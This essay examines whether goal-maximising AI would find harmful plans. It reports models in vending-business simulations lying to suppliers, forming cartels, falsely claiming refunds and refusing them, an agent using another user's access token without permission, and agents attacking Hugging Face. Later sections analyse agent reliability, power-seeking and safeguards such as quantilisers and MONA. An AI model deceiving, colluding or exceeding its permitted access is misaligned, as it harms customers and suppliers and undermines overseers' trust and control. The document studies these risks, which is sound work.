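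Inventing a rival offer is an old bargaining trick that will appear many times in a language model's training data. The idea probably came from there, but the models had to work out the figures from their own purchases. A much worse plan could arise the same way, with the general idea coming from a book and the details from the situation. These lies were also very short plans, since each needed only an email and brought its benefit almost at once.

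### Cartels and broken truces

Some models planned further ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals in the arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. When competitors became desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

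Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a more ambitious scheme, in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Controlling a rival's supply is an instrumental subgoal that would benefit Fable 5 only later. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

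Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models. The cheating began when GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately charged less. Breaking a cartel deceives the other sellers but benefits customers, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of the harm done.

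Customers also missed out on refunds. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes how Opus 4.6 told one customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A refund reduces the bank balance, and the prompt gives the model no reason to care whether customers are satisfied except that unhappy ones might buy less later.

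All this misconduct has a long history in human business, and none of the schemes described here is as strange as using people as fuel. A model trained on that history would be likely to suggest a cartel early, just as a model trained on how industry gets energy would suggest coal.

### One prompt and very different conduct

Models given the same prompt behaved quite differently in the results from Andon Labs and its leaderboard, which suggests that the goal alone did not produce the misconduct.

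| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None |

GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied. GPT-5.5 also quoted accurate prices. So, at least in this simulation, a model can do very well without deceiving anyone or departing from what the owner of a vending machine would plainly have meant.

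GPT-6 Astra's higher earnings don't show that deceit is unprofitable. It may have earned more because it was better at everything else, and it might have earned still more by lying. Some comparisons between related models suggest that lying can raise earnings. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw, and it made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from lying.

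Claude's conduct changed from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models, and its earnings fell. Deceptive negotiation returned with Fable 5. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

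Thirty refusals are reassuring but don't prove that Opus 5.5 would never collude. If it had a 10% chance of agreeing on each occasion, it would still refuse thirty times in a row about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because occasions within the same game resemble one another.

Opus 5.5 stopped one kind of misconduct but continued another. Cotra worried about this pattern when she imagined a model that learned not to cheat on tests but still falsified records. Andon Labs' results don't show what Anthropic changed in training, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. They do show that whether a plain goal leads to a harmful plan depends heavily on the model. Unlike Hay's stamp collector, a language model has habits from its training that affect every task. Opus 5.5's habits were strong enough to keep it out of cartels, even though the prompt mentioned only money.

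### When a model takes the setting for a game

Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 figured out that it was in a simulation, and Retail Systems says the same of the models in the later runs with Opus 5. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist quoted by Futurism, thinks this reflects a general change. A few years ago, models often didn't realise that they were AI systems, and now they have "a pretty good grasp on their situation".

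This makes the misconduct harder to interpret, because lying to suppliers who don't exist is more like bluffing at poker than like fraud. Anthropic's guidance for Claude says that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is generally acceptable, but that Claude should be careful because such environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. A model that follows this guidance might cheat imaginary suppliers but deal honestly with real ones.

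A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere, because training has rewarded good behaviour in tests. Opus 5.5's refusals to collude could partly reflect this. Simulated misconduct can therefore overstate or understate the real danger, and the direction of the error may differ between models.

In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but didn't give it the necessary credentials. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, instead of asking for access, it found another user's access token and used it without permission. The prompt contained no instruction to complete the task by any means, and the model could not have recalled the token's location from training. The plan was short, but the model worked it out from its surroundings while pursuing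 an ordinary goal.

A test can also affect people outside it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their main aim was apparently to understand how the test scored them.

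### Building factories and opening real shops

*Factorio*, a computer game about building factories, is closer to the paperclip story than a vending machine business is, because it involves manufacturing. The player mines ore, smelts it and connects machines until the factory can make complicated products. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) uses the game to test how well language models plan over long periods, write programs and manage resources.

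"Factorio Learning Environment" gave language models 24 structured tasks with fixed resources in the game Factorio, and an open-ended task of building the largest factory they could on a randomly generated map. The second has almost the same form as "make as many paperclips as possible". In the open-ended task, the models found ways to make the factory grow faster, such as electric drilling, but failed to automate complex products such as electronic circuits. In the structured tasks, they showed promising skill over short stretches but were poor at working out what had gone wrong.

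Electric drilling looks like the "get more energy" subgoal, but guides to *Factorio* recommend it to every beginner, so the models may have been repeating that advice. The results don't show whether the models would have used people as fuel, because the game's rules don't allow it. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their trouble with circuits is weak evidence about what newer ones could build.

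A real shop gives a model real customers and a much wider range of actions. In an experiment made public in June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending operation in Anthropic's office. The prompt, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), told it to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes the outcome as a hilarious failure and says Claude was plagued by hallucinations, which are made-up statements that a model presents as true.

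In December 2025, Anthropic and journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried again with a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. One Claude agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these purchases ruined the business. The agents did not act like ruthless maximisers, but both experiments used older models than the recent simulations, so they don't show that a model behaves better when the customers are real.

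Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closest to giving models an open-ended goal in the real world. Models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. They aren't limited to running a vending machine, so the prompt leaves room for very strange plans.

The plans have been very ordinary. The 15 businesses on display include Santa Picked Up, Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs. They had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money. Losses ranged from $18 to $503, with the funeral programmes losing the most. This is an early snapshot, and sales figures don't show whether the models treated anyone badly. But the results fit the idea that a language model first tries the kinds of plan its training text suggests. People who write about making money online mostly recommend small shops, which is what a model opened when plainly told to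 make a profit.

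## What limits on capability mean for the concern

A system that has found the human-fuel plan and ranked it first still has to get furnaces built, overcome people who resist, and keep the generators running while armies attack them. If a plan has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the plan, then the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. With 99% reliability at each step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. A 1,000-step plan needs about 99.93% reliability at each step to have an even chance of success.

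### Small gains in reliability

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around to ask how long a task a system can complete at a given success rate *s*. The answer is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For even odds, it gives these lengths:

| Reliability at each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
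| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps.

The researchers then tested execution separately from planning. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan of its own or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

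When Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include more wrong answers, models made more new mistakes, so the mistakes weren't independent. Making the models larger didn't solve this. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have the problem, and they could do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at a time with 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies a reliability of about 99.99% per step.

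Adding numbers is much easier than running a factory, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But the experiment shows that a system can fail to carry out a long plan even when someone gives it the plan, and that this weakness can shrink quickly.

### Steps that allow only one attempt

The formula is too pessimistic about steps that a system can check and repeat. If the system notices every failure and can retry the step once, 99% reliability becomes 99.99%, and a 100-step plan succeeds 99% of the time. Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model and found the newer model markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

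However, many steps in the human-fuel plan allow only one attempt. A system can reorder a furnace that arrives broken, but if it tries to capture the workers and fails, everybody knows what it is doing. Suppose 95 of the plan's 100 steps allow a second try and five don't. If each attempt has a 99% chance of success, the plan succeeds 94% of the time. If resistance lowers that chance to 80% for each of the five unrepeatable steps, the plan succeeds 32% of the time. Even if the other 95 steps never failed, it would succeed only 33% of the time.

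Failures can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a system fails at 1% of steps on average, but all the failures fall in half of its plans, where it fails at 2% of steps. It would complete 57% of its 100-step plans, compared with 37% if the failures were spread evenly. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and had mixed results on some others. It failed every time at about a third, so retrying would not help with those.

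### A half-life for AI agents

METR compares systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system usually finishes much faster.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and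 its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

This fitted the data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer.

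Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same data. On this curve, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

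*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curve alone can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average failure rate starts at 10.5% per hour. After ten hours, most of the runs that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to 3%, even though the rate for each task never changed.

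Running each task more than once can help separate these explanations. If a system completes half the tasks of a certain length and finds them all equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always completes half and never the others, both runs will succeed half the time. Zhao applied this method to METR's records. In the older data, the results for five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one that goes on for longer, which these data can't confirm. So nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

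### How long a task systems can finish

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

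METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

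The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work is harder than METR's tasks in other ways too. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal may change along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. So the 50% horizon for this work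 was a few hours at most, not a week.

The gap is even larger at higher reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real research tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were more than 30 times as long.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that an AI system had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 6 of 10 runs. If any failed step would have ended a run, that implies a success rate of about 98.4% per step. At that rate, a 1,000-step plan would succeed about once in 8.6 million attempts.

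### From a week to a year

An industrial plan would last for years. Suppose a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours attempts a project that would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, or about a year. Its chance of finishing depends heavily on which curve describes its failures.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | about 1 in 10^15 |
| Hamilton's curve with *k* = 0.6, as for AI agents | 1 in 1,400 |
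| METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 1 in 51 |
| Hamilton's curve with *k* = 0.37, as for people | 1 in 19 |

All four curves give the same result at 40 hours, so we can't use a measurement at that length to choose between them for a year. But failure is much more likely than success under all four.

Converting the whole economy to burn people would take far more than one person-year, but that total would exaggerate the difficulty, because different systems could do much of the work separately. For the same reason, METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. Building a hundred identical furnaces could be divided up in a similar way, but coordinating the plan against people who keep changing their response is much closer to a single long task.

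Many people expect these limits to be temporary. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months, or between five and six doublings. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled faster than that since 2024, every 89 days. On Ord's original model, raising the system's chance of finishing from 50% to 99% would take about six more doublings, or another 22 months.

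Such extrapolations assume that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but much harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has measured how hard year-long tasks are for AI systems.

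Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up. METR examined the company's data for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

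It is therefore unsafe to assume that systems will remain unable to finish a year-long plan for more than a few years. The gap between tests and real work could make the protection last longer than METR's trend suggests, but it doesn't make it permanent.

### Scattered mistakes or a wrong goal

How a system fails also matters. A machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal could spend years carrying out a plan to use people as fuel, whereas one that makes scattered mistakes would probably start the plan but fail to follow it through.

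*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. The researchers divided the models' errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Suppose a factory needs 100 coils of wire. A system that always orders 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A system that orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share from variance "error-incoherence", so the first system scores 0% and the second 100%.

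Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, for every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others, so they concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. This counts against the idea that a machine would consistently follow one wrong plan for years, at least for current models.

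But error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an improved system cuts its squared bias from 100 to 10 and its variance from 100 to 30. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although its total error has fallen from 200 to 40 and it has become much better at getting what it aims for. If it aims to make paperclips regardless of the harm to people, the improvement puts the workers in more danger.

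Variable results also don't prove that a system lacks a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a consistent aim, even if he only gets into some houses. And the study concerns models failing at tasks researchers gave them, whereas in the paperclip story the machine succeeds at its task and the harm comes from how it succeeds.

Incoherent systems can also do damage, but usually of a different kind. An agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake won't hide the backups to keep anyone from restoring the records.

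### Which abilities matter

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts a nuclear accident with a system that actively seeks power. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to defeat the people cleaning it. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

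- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

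A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaZero plans extremely well, but beating everyone at chess brings little power, and it models only the board. A program that designs aircraft wings better than any engineer might have an advanced capability but make no plans to act in the world. Claude Fable 5 showed some strategic awareness when it tried to make a rival vending business depend on it for stock, but this happened in a simulation, and a vending business is very different from a government.

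None of the three properties depends on whether the goal is simple. The objection that a simple maximiser wouldn't find such a plan is therefore most convincing when it is based on a specific missing ability that we can test for.

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires more than systems with all three properties. It also depends on premises about people's incentives to build them, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and their chances of overcoming humanity. He didn't claim that catastrophe was inevitable. In 2021, he put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% the following year.

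### Whether weaker systems would fail first

If the human-fuel plan would take a system far more capable than today's, weaker systems might try something similar and fail where people could see it. There is some evidence that visible failures lead people to put more effort into prevention. OpenAI's work on safety and alignment grew much faster after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company says the number of working weeks it recorded in this area rose by 77% between January and September.

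However, the strategically aware systems that matter most would give the least warning, because they could foresee titotal's deletion valley and wait. The failures people see would come mainly from systems that predict badly.

Many attempts could also make up for poor odds. If a plan has one chance in 1,400 and 1,000 copies of a system try it independently, there is about an even chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent. The first few failures would alert people, and if the copies share a weakness, all of them might fail at the same step. The argument from repeated attempts therefore applies better to small crimes that nobody notices than to open war.

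Harm doesn't require a long plan, which is a more serious problem for the reassuring view. A five-step fraud with 95% reliability at each step succeeds 77% of the time. In Andon Labs' simulation, each lie to a supplier took one email. A system that can't run a fuel industry might still break into a power company's network, and people could die in the resulting blackout.

Current limits on AI capability are good evidence against the human-fuel plan in the near future, because it would take many physical steps, many of which allow only one attempt. These limits are much weaker evidence against harm from a badly chosen objective. As capabilities grow, short plans become feasible before long ones, so the earliest serious harms will probably look more like fraud or hacking than a machine conquering the world.

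### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

Developers can also limit a system on purpose. Jessica Taylor proposed one method in 2016, the quantiliser, which picks at random from a set of good plans instead of always picking the best.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities for plans that people consider reasonably safe. This distribution might describe how human managers run paperclip factories. The quantiliser ranks the plans by predicted score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for a chosen fraction *q* of the total probability. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what a manager might do.

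Because the quantiliser chooses only from a fraction *q* of the base distribution, it makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under that distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of picking plans at random from the base distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of.

Suppose one in a million managers' plans would burn a worker, and that these plans score highest. A maximiser choosing among all the plans would pick one of them every time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would pick one at most once in 10,000 choices. If the designer lowered *q* to one in a million to make more paperclips, the guarantee would be worthless, because the burning plans could make up the entire top fraction.

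The base distribution also has to be safe. In the paperclip mill, 17 of the 243 plans make more than six clips, and all of them burn a worker. Those 17 are the top 7%, so a quantiliser that treated all 243 plans as equally likely and chose from the top 7% would burn a worker every time.

The guarantee also gets weaker if the system chooses each step separately. With *q* = 0.1, choosing a complete plan makes a harmful one at most ten times as likely. Choosing five steps one after another can multiply its probability by ten at each step, or by 100,000 overall.

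Ordinary guided search offers a similar protection if the search is short. A planner that draws 100 plans from its proposal distribution and keeps the best is at most 100 times as likely to choose a given plan as if it drew only one. If it draws a billion, that limit gives very little protection. More computing power can therefore remove the protection even if nobody changes the objective.

A quantiliser gives up performance in exchange for its guarantee. It usually picks a worse plan than the best one available, and it can't choose a plan with no probability in the base distribution, even if that plan is harmless and brilliant. A company competing with less cautious rivals would be tempted to keep lowering *q*.

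### Rewarding only what an overseer can judge

Researchers have also tried to stop training from producing harmful long plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses multi-step reward hacking, which is specification gaming spread over several actions.

In the mill's best plan, burning a worker at the third step makes no clips immediately but allows four more later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the burning with those later clips, and so makes it more likely. MONA credits each action only with its immediate results and with an overseer's judgement of whether it is a sensible step towards the goal. Burning a worker would therefore get no reward unless the overseer approved of it.

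The overseer can still look far ahead. Buying coal doesn't itself make clips, but a foreman would understand why it was useful and approve it. The overseer only needs to withhold approval from a step that has no good purpose they can see, even if they haven't uncovered the scheme behind it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings: programming, loan applications, and a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. The programming setting used test-driven development, in which the tests come before the code. A system that writes both could learn to write easy tests because they earn it more reward later. MONA removes this incentive because the later reward no longer strengthens the earlier choice. The researchers concluded that MONA can reduce multi-step reward hacking.

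This limit also prevents a system from learning a good long plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. Hardly any chess coach would approve of promoting a pawn to a knight to set up a checkmate hundreds of moves later. A factory might similarly miss a harmless way to save energy because the overseer didn't understand it. This loss grows as systems become better than their overseers at planning, which is also when developers would gain most from relaxing the limit.

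MONA also depends on the overseer's judgement and honesty. An overseer who wanted more paperclips regardless of the harm could approve a plan to burn people as fuel. And since MONA limits only what a system learns during training, a developer could undo much of its effect by connecting the trained system to a planner that searches many steps ahead.
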